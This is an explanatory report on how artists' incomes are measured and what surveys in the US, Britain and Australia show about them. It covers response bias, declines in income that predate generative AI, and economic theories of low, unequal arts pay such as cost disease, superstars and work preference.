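# Artists' incomes and the effect of generative AI on creative work

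## Who counts as an artist, and how is income measured?

Artists are people who make or perform creative work with professional intent, such as illustrators, novelists, session musicians, photographers, actors and dancers. Since about 2022, they have competed for some commissions with generative AI models. These can turn a typed sentence into a finished book cover, a photorealistic portrait of an invented person, a short story, a song with vocals, a narrator's voice or a video clip with sound, usually within minutes and for little money. Companies trained these models on huge collections of human work, often without paying the people who made it.

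One argument in the debate over generative AI is that if artists are already struggling financially, a modest loss of work could push many of them out of the profession, while people in a better-paid occupation would absorb the same loss. The premise is hard to check. Gwendolyn Rugg, who led a national survey of American artists, said of the "starving artist" in Connecticut Public's *As a labor force, artists are 'invisible.'* (2025) that "there's actually surprisingly little reliable data out there to back this up". One difficulty is deciding whom to count. Artists make up 1.6 percent of the American labour force under one definition and 18 percent of American adults under another.

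### Counting by main job

Official statistics sort people by occupation. The Census Bureau's *About Occupation* defines an employed person's occupation as the job they held in the previous week, or the one that took the most hours if they had more than one. The National Endowment for the Arts, the US federal arts agency, treats 11 occupations as artistic: architects, designers, actors, announcers, entertainers, photographers, writers and authors, musicians, dancers and choreographers, producers and directors, and a group that combines fine artists with art directors and animators.

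The National Endowment for the Arts' *Who Are the Artists?* (2025) counts 2.8 million artists in 2023, up 36 percent from 2010. About 37 percent of them, or 1,033,000, are designers. Designers and the 274,000 architects together make up nearly half of the total. Musicians number 230,000. So a federal figure for the typical artist depends heavily on people who design products, interiors and buildings, most of whom are on a company's payroll. The count excludes art teachers in schools.

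The main-job rule is close to researchers' definition of a primary-occupation artist, someone who spends at least half of their working time on their art. Under the main-job rule, a painter who spends 25 hours a week painting and selling pictures and 20 hours tending bar counts as an artist. If she works ten more hours at the bar, the official count classes her as a bartender, even though she paints as much as before. *New Report Reveals Findings on Artists and Other Cultural Workers*, an Endowment notice about its 2019 study, reported that about 333,000 people like her worked as artists in a second job, on top of nearly 2.5 million whose main job was artistic.

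The Current Population Survey, a monthly federal survey of households, records second jobs. About 9 percent of people whose main job was as an artist held a second job in 2023, compared with 5 percent of the whole labour force, according to the National Endowment for the Arts' *What is the Labor Market Status of Artists and Other Cultural Workers?* (2024). Nearly all of the artists' second jobs were outside the arts.

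Some artists also don't fit an obvious job category. ArtsJournal (2024) describes a proposal by Joanna Woronkowicz, who studies arts policy at Indiana University, to add official job codes for interdisciplinary artists and for game designers.

### Screening for a creative practice

An alternative is to ask people what they make and how seriously they go about it. Rugg, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *National Survey of Artists*, did this for NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in the autumn of 2024. They began with a list of activities and avoided mentioning artists, so as not to put the idea into anyone's head. To qualify, a person had to pass five tests:

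- **Practice.** They had done at least one listed activity other than design in the past 12 months. Some 97 percent of adults had.
- **Engagement.** They did it as a professional, former professional, teacher or culture bearer (someone who learned a tradition from elders and passes it on), and not only as a hobbyist or student. This cut the field to 29 percent.
- **Audience.** They made most of the work for clients, their community, others in the field or the general public, and not just for themselves and people they knew. About 22 percent passed this test and the two above it.
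- **Recognition.** Someone beyond friends and family thought of them as an artist.
- **Hours.** They spent more than zero hours on it in a typical week.

Just over 18 percent of adults passed all five tests, which is about 48 million of the country's roughly 265 million adults and about 17 times the official count. The last test is very easy to pass, which helps explain why the median artist in the survey spent 15 hours a week on art, a third spent eight hours or fewer, and 23 percent did not call themselves artists. Former professionals, including retired ones, can also qualify. The people counted have a serious artistic practice, but many never expected to live on their art income, so low art income among them is weaker evidence of hardship than the same figure would be for full-time illustrators.

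NORC left out people who did only design. Rugg and colleagues explain that designers tend to have conventional jobs, which existing surveys already capture, and that they wanted to reach the artists those surveys miss. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it excludes a group with steadier work, and with it many graphic designers, whose work image models can imitate fairly readily.

NORC defines a person's main job as the one that paid the most, while the Census Bureau defines it as the one that took the most hours. If a painter spends 25 hours a week painting and fewer hours bartending, but earns more from bartending, her main job is painting in federal data and bartending in NORC's.

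### Surveys of members, and who answers them

Much of what is known about writers and visual artists in Britain comes from surveys of working artists listed by copyright societies and unions. These surveys usually use stricter definitions than NORC's. For instance, *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (2022) defines a "main income author" as someone who gets at least half of their individual income from writing, whereas the primary-occupation test is based on time.

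Few people reply to these surveys. That survey went to 60,000 writers and, according to Creative PEC's *Authors' Earnings in the UK*, received just over 2,700 responses, or about 4.5 percent. Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer (2024) contacted about 10,000 freelance journalists and received almost 500 responses.

A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but its results will be skewed if the people who answer differ in income from those who don't. Suppose a society has 10,000 members, half of them struggling and half comfortable. If 6 percent of the struggling members and 3 percent of the comfortable ones reply, the society receives 450 answers, a response rate of 4.5 percent. Two-thirds of those answers come from struggling members, and the society could not tell from the answers alone that this group was overrepresented.

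Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues surveyed 1,451 British visual artists for DACS, a copyright society. DACS's call for responses, *Artists*, invited people to take part "to support our campaigns for fair pay" and offered a £500 prize draw. Artists who feel underpaid have more reason to respond to that appeal, which may bias the sample towards them. The bias could also run the other way, since people who have already given up on art may ignore the email or have left the society. If the bias stays the same from one survey to the next, the trend in incomes can still be informative even if the level is wrong. But anger about AI could change who replies, which would make the trend unreliable too.

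The clearest case of selection comes from New York. SMU DataArts' *Counting the Uncounted* (2025) describes a 2022 survey of 13,777 artists in the state. Their median household income was $20,000, against about $122,000 for artists in federal data, and the paper treats the gap as a sign of how many artists federal data miss. Yet almost 90 percent of the respondents came through applications to a scheme that paid artists $1,000 a month and admitted only those below a local income threshold, so a low median was guaranteed. The survey is good evidence that thousands of poor artists exist in New York, but it can tell us very little about what share of artists are poor.

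NORC's *National Survey of Artists* had a better design, with a core sample drawn at random, but it had the same problem. Its technical report (Bloss, Rugg and colleagues, 2025) gives a cumulative response rate of 3.9 percent for that core. This is the share of households that joined NORC's standing panel (26.4 percent), multiplied by the share that stayed (77.2 percent) and the share of invited members who completed this survey (19.3 percent). The team added 771 people from a commercial opt-in panel and 512 arts graduates, and weighted the answers. Weighting normally adjusts a sample to match known facts about the population, but no such facts exist for artists, so the team built its targets from the people who completed the screening questions. The weights can correct for too few young or Hispanic people answering, but not fully for creative people being more willing to answer. The team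 had expected 8 percent of those screened to qualify and found 19 percent, which might mean that artists are more common than previously thought or that they were more likely to respond. The stated margin of error, about 3 percentage points either way, cannot show which explanation is right.

### Three incomes for one person

A singer might earn $6,000 a year from performing and $24,000 from an office job, and have a partner who earns $60,000. Her income from art is $6,000, her total personal income is $30,000 and her household income is $90,000. An advocate could cite the first figure and a sceptic the last, and both would be right. If she loses half of her performing work to a generative model, her art income falls by 50 percent, her personal income by 10 percent and her household income by about 3 percent.

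Federal figures measure personal earnings. The National Endowment for the Arts' *What Are the Earnings for Artists and Other Cultural Workers?* counts wages and net self-employment income from all jobs over the past 12 months, so a photographer's earnings include whatever she made waiting tables. Its measure of household income includes everyone aged 15 or over in the home, related or not, so a dancer with three flatmates can have a high household income even if she earns little. British surveys more often isolate money from the art itself. Ehlinger and colleagues report a median for self-employed income only, so it isn't directly comparable to an ordinary worker's total pay. Household income can differ greatly from what artists earn themselves. CREATe, the University of Glasgow research centre behind the British surveys, found a median household income of £50,000 among the authors it surveyed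 in 2022, many of whom seem to rely on someone else's earnings.

Income from art is the right measure of whether AI displaces artists, meaning that they lose paid work because AI now does it. Household income matters more for assessing precarity, meaning income so low, irregular or uninsured that a small loss causes hardship.

### Mean and median

The mean is total income divided by the number of people. The median is the amount that half the group earns less than and half earns more than. The two are fairly close in most occupations, but often not in the arts, because a few artists earn a great deal.

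Suppose ten novelists earn $0, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $6,000, $7,000, $9,000, $18,000 and $150,000 from writing. Their mean income is $20,000, but the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth incomes, is $5,000. Nine of the ten earn less than the mean because one earns three-quarters of the $200,000 total. Real incomes can be as uneven. CREATe found that British writers whose primary occupation was writing received a mean of £21,495 and a median of £3,720 from publishers in 2018.

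Now suppose AI-written books halve the income of everyone except the bestseller. The median falls by 50 percent, to $2,500, but the mean falls by only 12.5 percent, to $17,500. Total spending on novels would barely reflect the loss to most novelists. The median can also mislead when people leave the profession. If the two lowest earners in the original group give up writing and drop out of the data, the median of the remaining eight rises to $6,500, even though nobody earns more.

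### What payroll data miss

The best-known American job figures come from a monthly survey of employers, which counts jobs on payrolls and leaves out self-employed people who have not incorporated a business. The household survey counts each person once and includes the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*.

The omission of self-employed workers from payroll data is tolerable for most occupations but large for artists. The National Endowment for the Arts' *How Many Artists and Other Cultural Workers are Employed in Arts Organizations* (2025) shows that about 33 percent of artists were self-employed in 2022, compared with 10 percent of all workers. Among photographers, the share was 59 percent. These shares somewhat overstate the gap because they include artists with incorporated businesses, whom payroll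 data can pick up. Still, the payroll count does not change when a magazine stops commissioning freelance illustrators, because it never included them.

Household surveys still count an illustrator who loses half her commissions as employed, so the loss shows only in her hours and earnings. The sample is also small, at around 60,000 households a month. A monthly change in total national employment has to reach about 600,000 to be statistically significant in the household survey, compared with 136,000 in the payroll survey. Estimates for a single artistic occupation rest on far fewer people, so they fluctuate more.

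### Difference-in-differences

Even perfect income data would not show what caused a fall. Illustrators might earn less after an image model appears because of the model, or because publishers cut their budgets that year. The commonest way to separate the two is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that was not affected. Here are invented monthly earnings for freelance illustrators and for freelance builders of stage sets, whose work an image model cannot do:

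| | Before the model | After the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | $1,000 | $780 | −$220 |
| Set builders | $900 | $800 | −$100 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −$120 |

Set builders lost $100 to other causes. Subtracting that from the $220 that illustrators lost leaves $120 as the estimated effect of the model.

The estimate is right only if illustrators' earnings would also have fallen by $100 without the model. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually check whether the two groups' earnings moved in parallel for some months or years beforehand. That supports the assumption but doesn't prove that it held afterwards. The estimate also depends on whether the groups would have moved alike in dollars or in percentages. If in percentages, illustrators would have lost 11 percent anyway, and the estimated effect shrinks to about $109.

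The comparison can also be misleading when people change or leave occupations. If displaced illustrators take up set building and drive down pay there, the comparison group's income falls too, and the effect looks smaller than it is. The effect also looks too small if the worst-hit illustrators quit, because the average income of those who stay falls less. Studies of many occupations often choose the affected group by its exposure, an estimate of how much of a job a model could do or speed up. If that estimate is poor, both groups will include affected people. The comparison also misses any loss that hits both groups equally, even when AI caused all of it.

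## How much do artists earn?

Estimates of what American artists earn range from very low to comfortable. In NORC's national survey, the median artist with a job earned $15,000 from their best-paying job. In federal data, the median full-time artist earned $70,170, more than the median full-time worker. British surveys of working writers and visual artists found incomes closer to the lower figure. These surveys also go back further and show that British writers' typical freelance income had already fallen by 60 percent, after adjusting for inflation, before generative models came into wide use.

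### What American artists earn from their jobs

Rugg and colleagues surveyed 2,618 artists for NORC between September and November 2024. About 80 percent had done some paid work in the previous 12 months, and the median income from their main job was $15,000. Of that group, 27 percent earned less than $2,500 from their main job and 23 percent earned $50,000 or more. Only 22 percent earned between $2,500 and $20,000, the range that contains the median, so few artists earned close to the median.

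The $15,000 covers only artists' main jobs, and many of those jobs were not in making art. About 29 percent were outside the arts, most often in health care, sales or education, and about another 12 percent were in teaching art. The figure also leaves out other income. Some 37 percent of artists had a second job, which brought in a median of $4,000, and 11 percent had three or more jobs. More than half received some money from selling or reproducing their work.

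Short hours account for much of the low pay. The median main job took 25 hours a week, 61 percent of main jobs were part-time and 36 percent were temporary. Half of the people with a main job were self-employed in it. Someone who earned $15,000 by working 25 hours a week all year would make about $11.50 an hour. Many of these jobs lasted only part of the year, so the true hourly rate may well be higher.

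Only 15 percent of part-timers said their main reason was that part-time work was all they could find. Another 28 percent had full-time work as well, 23 percent preferred part-time hours, and 23 percent cited personal circumstances. Those circumstances presumably include illness and caring for relatives, so the rest weren't necessarily content. Still, these answers make the $15,000 weaker evidence of thwarted careers than it first appears.

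### Why the federal figures are so much higher

The National Endowment for the Arts separates people who worked at least 35 hours a week for at least 50 weeks of the year from everyone who worked less. These are its median earnings for 2023, by main occupation:

| Occupation | Full time | Part time |
|---|---|---|
| Architects | $99,630 | $42,330 |
| Producers and directors | $77,250 | $50,690 |
| Writers and authors | $71,090 | $20,070 |
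| Designers | $66,100 | $22,400 |
| Actors | $60,610 | $16,280 |
| Announcers | $59,120 | $17,320 |
| Fine artists, art directors and animators | $54,990 | $16,160 |
| Musicians | $53,910 | $16,200 |
| Photographers | $50,910 | $20,080 |
| Entertainers | $50,420 | $19,510 |
| Dancers and choreographers | $39,230 | $18,700 |
| **All artists** | **$70,170** | **$20,380** |
| **All workers** | **$61,170** | **$19,330** |

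In the federal data, an actor who works 60 hours a week for 40 weeks of the year counts as part-time. The median part-time artist earned $20,380, not far from NORC's $15,000. This is the fairer comparison because most of the main jobs in NORC's survey were part-time. Part of the remaining gap arises because the federal figure covers all of a person's jobs, while NORC's covers only the best-paid one. NORC's survey also includes people with a small artistic practice, whom the federal data leave out if their main job is something else.

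The finding that artists out-earn other workers also depends a good deal on architects and designers. They make up nearly half of the artists in federal data, whereas NORC excluded people who did only design. Full-time musicians, photographers, fine artists and dancers all had lower median earnings than full-time workers in general.

Education also explains part of the advantage. Artists are more likely than other workers to have a degree, but they don't earn more than people with similar degrees. Full-time artists with a bachelor's degree earned a median of $73,160, compared with $76,380 for all full-time workers with one. Those with a master's degree or higher earned 15 percent less than their peers. SMU DataArts' *Chicago's Creative Workforce* (2026), which also used census data, found that the city's creative workers earn less than comparable workers in other occupations.

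Full-time artists aged 18 to 29 earned a median of $50,950 in 2023, compared with $40,780 for all full-time workers of that age, according to the National Endowment for the Arts' *Indicator A.8* (2025). But the artists' figure includes only people whose main job is as an artist, so it omits many young people who are struggling to get started and spend most of their working hours on other jobs.

### British writers and visual artists

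*UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* reports that people whose primary occupation is writing had a median freelance writing income of £7,000 in the 2020/21 tax year, based on 588 responses. Their median personal income from all sources was £21,479, and their median household income was £45,000.

The £7,000 median probably understates what a committed writer can earn. About a fifth of the primary-occupation writers described themselves as academics. A lecturer who spends most of her week writing can be included in this group, but her university salary isn't freelance writing income, so she lowers the median without being poor. Writers who live entirely from writing, 19 percent of the group, are a better guide to what the profession pays. Their median income was £16,000, which is still below a living wage.

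Earnings are very unequal. The top tenth of all the authors surveyed received 47 percent of the group's total personal income, which includes salaries from other jobs. CREATe's *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2018* (2019) had put the top tenth's share of earnings from writing alone at about 70 percent. The difference isn't evidence that inequality fell sharply in four years, because salaries from other jobs are more evenly spread than earnings from writing.

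The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone earns the same, to 1, where one person earns everything. For freelance writing income among people whose primary occupation is writing, it rose from 0.63 in 2004/05 to 0.69 in 2012/13 and has stayed close to that level since.

Visual artists earn somewhat more from their art than writers do from writing. CREATe's *New Report* (2024), which summarises the survey by Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues, gives a median self-employed income of £12,500 for artists whose primary occupation is art. The median was £7,500 for women, £12,500 for men and £3,750 for disabled artists. Many artists take other jobs, 46 percent of them outside creative work. Even so, the University of Glasgow's *Research into artists' earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* (2024) puts their median income from all work at only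 £17,500.

The *Artists Livelihoods Report* (2026), a newer survey that asked about income in 2024, also found a median of £12,500, but its figure includes money from teaching and running workshops. Respondents earned much less from sales alone, with 56 percent making under £5,000 and 13 percent making over £15,000. Creative United's *Understanding UK artists livelihoods* adds that fewer than 10 percent of the same respondents made more than £25,000 from sales. It is somewhat reassuring that two separate surveys found similar medians, though both relied on artists who chose to respond.

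### Musicians and screen actors

The best recent earnings data for American musicians are the federal medians of $53,910 for full-time work and $16,200 for part-time work. These figures leave out the many people who seem to play seriously but earn their living from other work. Music was the most important art form for 17 percent of the artists in NORC's survey, but only 6 percent of the artists with jobs worked mainly as musicians. Some of the other musicians teach, but for many, music must bring in little or none of their income.

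Qualifying for the health plan of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, is a rough test of whether an actor earns a modest living from acting. Members must earn $28,090 under union contracts for 2026 coverage, or $28,933 for 2027, or else work 108 days, according to SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *Earned Eligibility*. In November 2026, the union's president, Sean Astin, said that "a substantial majority of our members do not qualify", according to Inquisitr's *SAG-AFTRA board creates universal healthcare task force* (2026).

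The exact share without cover is harder to establish. *Hollywood Actors Losing Health Insurance Make Desperate Public Pleas* (Hudson, 2026) puts it at about 90 percent, but this is a Breitbart article repeating a figure from Variety. It also gets the plan's future thresholds wrong, giving $32,533 for 2030 when the plan's own schedule lists $31,616. The 90 percent figure may be about right, but it needs a better source.

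Hudson also reports a minimum of $1,283 a day for speaking roles in productions with budgets of $2 million or more. At that rate, a member would qualify after 22 days of work in a year. If most members fall short, most get less than about a month of well-paid screen work a year.

This doesn't mean most of them are poor, since members can include occasional actors, and earnings from the stage or an office job don't count towards the threshold. But those who depend on screen work seem to be in difficulty. In October 2026, *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* (Fuster, 2026) reported that many members were struggling to pay their union dues and qualify for health cover as jobs became scarcer.

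Evidence from Britain is similar. CREATe's *UK Audiovisual Performers* (2024) describes a survey of 2,469 performers. Their incomes were highly unequal, and they supplemented their earnings with other work and money from their households.

### Australia, Canada and elsewhere

Australian artists had a mean total income of A$54,500 in the 2021–22 financial year, 26 percent below the workforce average, according to Creative Australia, the government's arts agency. The typical artist probably earned less than the mean, and even less from art alone, because the figure includes income from all sources.

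A steady second job is one of the main ways artists survive on an unsteady income from art, but in Australia these jobs have become much less steady. The share of artists working freelance in arts-related jobs, such as teaching, rose from 40 to 59 percent between surveys, and in jobs outside the arts it rose from 26 to 56 percent. In their creative work, some 78 percent of artists are freelance or self-employed, which has long been the case.

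The Canadian evidence is older and concerns writers. CREATe's 2018 study lists several foreign surveys that found low and falling incomes, including a 2015 report by the Writers' Union of Canada with "Doing More and Making Less" in its title. Another, by the US Authors Guild, reported in January 2019 that American authors' earnings had fallen 42 percent over about a decade. The surveys used different methods, so the sizes of the falls can't be compared, but writers in several countries were reporting low and falling incomes years before generative AI could have been a cause.

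### Household support, savings and money worries

Low earnings cause less hardship when someone else in the home earns well. In NORC's survey, 31 percent of artists had received money, loans or other financial help from someone in their household in the past year, and 31 percent had received it from family or friends outside the household. Almost half had received no help from either group.

Household incomes in the survey vary as widely as earnings do. In 2023, a quarter of artists lived in households with incomes below $30,000, and 27 percent lived in households with $100,000 or more. The median was between $50,000 and $75,000. The federal median for artists' households is much higher, at $122,550, and exceeds the $111,940 median for all workers' households. The two medians for artists probably differ in part because the federal figure covers people with jobs, while about a fifth of the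 artists NORC surveyed had done no paid work in the past year, often because they were retired or in poor health.

In Britain, artists' household earnings seem to be roughly average. The *Artists Livelihoods Report* found that nearly half of its respondents live in households that earn less than the national median. The report presents this as a sign of modest means, but half of all households are below the median by definition, so one would expect about the same result from a random group of people.

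An artist with an average household income can still be financially vulnerable if a partner loses a job or the couple separates. Savings and other assets are a better measure of how large a loss someone could absorb. About one in six of the artists NORC surveyed had no assets or less than $2,500 in total, counting homes, cars and bank accounts, while 40 percent owned their home and 40 percent had a retirement account. Among those with any assets, 13 percent put the total above $500,000. Forty-three percent of the artists had credit card debt, and 17 percent had medical debt.

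British artists may have less savings to fall back on. Artquest's *Who Gets to be an Artist* reports that 28 percent of the artists it surveyed didn't have enough savings to last a month, and only 8 percent had enough for a year. Nearly a third had taken on more debt in the past year, and nearly 15 percent had used a food bank. Just over a quarter had taken work outside their art for the first time. These figures measure financial insecurity more directly than most income figures do.

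Rugg and colleagues also asked artists about their worries for the coming month. About 57 percent were at least somewhat worried about one or more of six things, and 8 percent about all six. The most common worry was paying debts (39 percent), followed by medical costs (32 percent), getting enough hours of work (31 percent), and rent or mortgage payments and utility bills (30 percent each). About 22 percent worried about having enough to eat. The researchers asked only artists these questions, so the results can't show whether artists worry more than other people with similar incomes.

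NORC's *National Survey of Artists Sheds Light on Invisible Workforce* (2026) reports that 37 percent of artists receive some form of public assistance, but that category includes Social Security, the federal pension and disability scheme, which 20 percent of artists received. Fifteen percent were on state or local welfare.

About 84 percent of the artists had health insurance, but fewer than a third of those got any of it through their main job. Others relied on a partner's employer, a government programme or a policy they bought themselves. An artist who loses commissions will therefore often keep her insurance, whereas an employee who loses a job might not. But just 23 percent of artists had paid sick leave, and an artist without it can lose her income as soon as she falls ill.

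These measures suggest that a large minority of artists, somewhere between a sixth and a third, have very little to fall back on. A similar number are fairly secure, so it is too strong to say that artists in general are financially insecure.

### How much did incomes fall before generative models?

Image models came into wide use in the second half of 2022, and OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November that year. Any earlier fall in income must have had other causes. British writers have the longest series. These are medians for primary-occupation writers, and all but the first column of figures are in 2021 pounds:

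| Tax year | Writing income, as reported | Writing income, real | Personal income, real | Household income, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004/05 | £12,330 | £17,608 | £36,183 | £52,839 |
| 2012/13 | £11,000 | £12,455 | £30,571 | £56,613 |
| 2016/17 | £10,497 | £11,329 | £26,981 | £53,962 |
| 2019/20 | £8,000 | £8,207 | £24,570 | £50,166 |
| 2020/21 | £7,000 | £7,000 | £21,479 | £45,000 |

Over these 16 years, income from writing fell by 60 percent in real terms, personal income by 41 percent and household income by 15 percent. Most of the fall in writing income, 53 percent, had happened by 2019/20, almost entirely before the pandemic. None of the fall can be due to ChatGPT. The University of Glasgow's *Future of UK's writing profession is under threat* (2022) appeared on 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, but the writers had answered the survey between February and April,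 about a tax year that ended in April 2021. The researchers attribute the recent acceleration to Covid-19, Brexit and the cost of living.

The size of the fall depends partly on how inflation is measured. CREATe's 2018 study put the first survey's £12,330 at £18,013 in 2018 money and reported a 42 percent decline by that year. The 2022 study put it at £17,608 in 2021 money. Prices rose between 2018 and 2021, so the second figure should have been higher. The 2018 study must have used a measure of inflation that rises faster. The decline from the first survey to the 2018 one was 36 percent by the 2022 study's method.

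Different people answered each survey, which is a bigger source of doubt. About 5 percent of the writers invited completed the 2018 survey, and a similar share responded in 2022. The comparison between the last two rows of the table is more reliable because the same writers reported both years in a single survey. It shows a real fall of 15 percent in one year, during the pandemic. The longer decline is probably real as well, since it is large and appears in every round, but the 60 percent figure is approximate.

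Another often-quoted trend, the fall in the share of primary-occupation writers who earn all their income from writing, is less reliable. The share was 40 percent in the 2006 survey, 28 percent in 2018 and 19 percent in 2022, but Queen Mary University of London's *Report finds authors are increasingly on the bread line* put it at 11.5 percent in 2013. The share is unlikely to have more than doubled by 2018 while pay was falling, so the question or the mix of respondents probably changed. Fewer writers probably live from writing alone than in the mid-2000s, but these figures can't show how quickly the share fell.

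For British visual artists, there are earnings figures for only two years, 2010 and 2023, and sources disagree on the size of the fall between them. The University of Glasgow's announcement gave a 40 percent decrease, from £16,000 to £12,500. That can't be right, because the drop is 22 percent before inflation and, according to CREATe's own summary, 47.5 percent after it. The 47.5 percent figure is the better one, because it implies that £16,000 in 2010 was worth about £23,800 in 2023, which roughly matches the rise in British consumer prices.

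However, the two surveys may have had different mixes of respondents. The 2010 survey covered designers as well as fine artists, illustrators and photographers (Kretschmer, Bently and colleagues, *Copyright Contracts and Earnings of Visual Creators*, 2011). If designers earned more and the later survey included fewer of them, part of the drop would come from the change in who took part. Martin Kretschmer, who worked on both surveys, says the decline affected illustrators, photographers and fine artists, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation. The response rate is also unclear, because CREATe usually recruits through copyright societies, unions and other networks, and nobody knows how many artists see the invitation.

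Two data points can't show when the income was lost. A constant rate of decline would have been about 5 percent a year. Image models were widely available only in the last of the 13 years. The actual decline was surely less even, and 2023 could have been much worse than average. But there were other large shocks in the same period. More than half of the artists surveyed said Brexit had changed demand for their work, nearly always for the worse. In 2011, Kretschmer, Bently and colleagues had found less change in most fields over the previous decade than they expected, so visual artists' incomes seem to have begun their steep fall later than writers' incomes did.

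American artists with full-time jobs had no comparable decline. Their median earnings rose by 5 percent in real terms between 2015 and 2023, with little change after 2019, while the median for all full-time workers rose by 8 percent. The median for fine artists, art directors and animators did fall, from $63,650 in 2015 to $58,050 in 2019 and $54,990 in 2023, but about two-thirds of the drop came before 2019, and the later drop was not statistically significant. Actors' median rose by a third after 2019. Between 2022 and 2023, earnings fell measurably only for dancers, producers and architects. This is mildly reassuring about the first year of image and text models, though these medians exclude anyone who had lost full-time work because of them.

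Artquest's *Artists Earnings*, a British comparison that spans the arrival of generative models, reports that the share of artists who said they earned regularly from their practice fell from 49 percent in 2022 to 30 percent in 2024. Photographers, who had been more likely than others to earn regularly, fell from 15 to 5 percent of respondents over the same period. When Artquest removed them from both years, the share earning regularly still fell from 46 to 30 percent. Other changes in the sample, such as a shift towards younger or less established artists, could still explain some of the fall. British artists also faced a steep rise in living costs in those two years, which may have cut sales and commissions. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the survey records only whether artists earned regularly, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other possible causes.

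## Why are artists' incomes low and unequal?

Writers' incomes were falling long before generative models could have affected them, so the main causes of low pay in the arts must be older. Economists have been proposing explanations since the 1960s. Some concern what audiences buy, such as live performance, which becomes more expensive relative to other things, and cheap copies, which let a few stars serve everyone. Others concern artists, who give up pay for time to create and keep entering a field where most people earn little.

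### Cost disease

A string quartet needs four musicians and about half an hour to perform a piece by Mozart, just as it did in the eighteenth century. Workers in most other industries now produce far more in an hour than they did then. William Baumol and William Bowen's *Performing Arts* (1966) used this difference to develop the theory that economists now call cost disease.

Baumol and Bowen estimated that productivity across the American economy had grown roughly 2 percent a year over the previous half-century. If wages rise at that rate everywhere, a car factory can pay 2 percent more each year without raising its prices, because each worker makes 2 percent more cars. A quartet that pays its players 2 percent more still gives the same number of concerts, so each concert costs 2 percent more. Compounded over 35 years, this makes the concert about twice as expensive relative to the car.

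Baumol's cost disease explains rising costs better than it explains low pay. In Baumol's argument, as Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* describes it, a quartet has to raise wages to keep its players from leaving for other work. Musicians' pay can fall behind only if concert organisers can't cover the higher cost and the musicians stay anyway. The economist Peter Albin expected live performance to wither for lack of talent unless someone financed higher salaries. But Rengers and Madden (2000), in *Living Art*, describe sustained growth in arts employment around the world despite low and sometimes falling pay, so something other than wages must be keeping people in the arts.

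Cost disease isn't special to the arts either. Barbers have it too, and ArtsJournal's *Cost Disease in the Arts* (2017) points out that nobody wants to subsidise them for that reason. Barbers raise their prices, and customers pay because productivity growth has made them rich enough to afford it. Patti (2019), in *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease*, cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's observation that quartets cost more only because other industries have improved, and Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold* finds much the same point in Baumol's 2012 book. Concert halls and theatres had trouble because audiences didn't spend enough of their new wealth there. Albin reports that, in Baumol and Bowen's data, people spent more on live performance as their incomes rose, but a smaller share of each additional dollar.

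The theory of cost disease also covers only some artists. The sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger (2006), in *Artistic Labor Markets*, argues that the long-term employment on which cost disease depends survives only in large organisations with heavy subsidies and sponsorship. The theory has little bearing on freelance illustrators or novelists, whose publishers can copy their work for very little. Albin thought copying made matters worse for live performers, because each improvement in records, films and broadcasts strengthened their competitors.

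### Superstars

Cheap copies also make artists' incomes more unequal. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that such copies let a slightly better performer take most of a market. Suppose there are two sopranos and 100,000 listeners, each willing to pay $2 more to hear the better one. If the sopranos sing only in concert halls, each can perform for 50,000 people a year. Both sell out, one at $22 a ticket and the other at $20, so the better singer earns 10 percent more.

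Recording removes the limit on seats, so the better singer can now supply all 100,000 listeners. Her rival can win them back only by charging over $2 less per copy, and the better singer can afford to match that cut because another copy costs her almost nothing. As a result, a small difference in talent can let one singer earn a fortune while the other can't make a living from singing.

Rosen's theory fits the very unequal earnings of British writers. But unequal earnings don't show that the highest earners are better artists. Adler (2005) disagrees with Rosen on this point in *Stardom and Talent*, arguing that people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others, so they tend to choose artists who already have a following. One of two equally gifted singers can become a star because slightly more people happened to hear her first.

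William Hamlen tested the link between talent and success on 115 singers who were recording between 1955 and 1987. Better voices sold more records, but sales rose less than in proportion to voice quality, whereas under Rosen's theory they should rise more than in proportion. The test isn't decisive, since people buy pop records for more than the voice. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, also questions Rosen's theory on theoretical grounds, arguing that a few sellers can dominate even without Rosen's conditions and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings.

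Whether talent or luck makes the star, neither version explains why the other singer doesn't take up better-paid work.

### Work preference

David Throsby's *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour* (1994) assumes that artists want to spend time on their art and take other jobs to pay for it, whereas standard labour economics assumes that people work only for the income.

In the model, an artist splits her working time between art, which takes a share L, and other work, which takes the rest. She chooses L and the quantity of goods she buys, x, so as to

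**maximise U(L, x), subject to aL + n(1 − L) = px**

Here U is her satisfaction, a is what full-time art would pay, n is what a full-time job elsewhere would pay, and p is the price of goods. The constraint means she spends what she earns. Art adds to her satisfaction directly, while other work brings only money. In the model, other work pays better, so n is larger than a.

In the strict version, she wants only a basic quantity of goods, x*, and gives the rest of her time to art. Rearranging the constraint gives **L = (n − px*)/(n − a)**. Suppose she works 50 hours a week and needs $600 to live on:

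| | Art, per hour | Other work, per hour | Hours on art | Income from art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $8 | $16 | 25.0 | $200 |
| Other work pays more | $8 | $20 | 33.3 | $267 |
| Art pays more | $10 | $16 | 33.3 | $333 |
| Art pays half as much | $4 | $16 | 16.7 | $67 |
| Other work pays less | $8 | $14 | 16.7 | $133 |

Surprisingly, a raise in her other job leads her to do less of it. At $16 an hour, she needs 25 hours of other work to pay her bills, but at $20 she needs only 16.7, and she spends the extra time on art. Papandrea and Albon get the same result from a different model in *A Model of Employment in the Arts* (2004).

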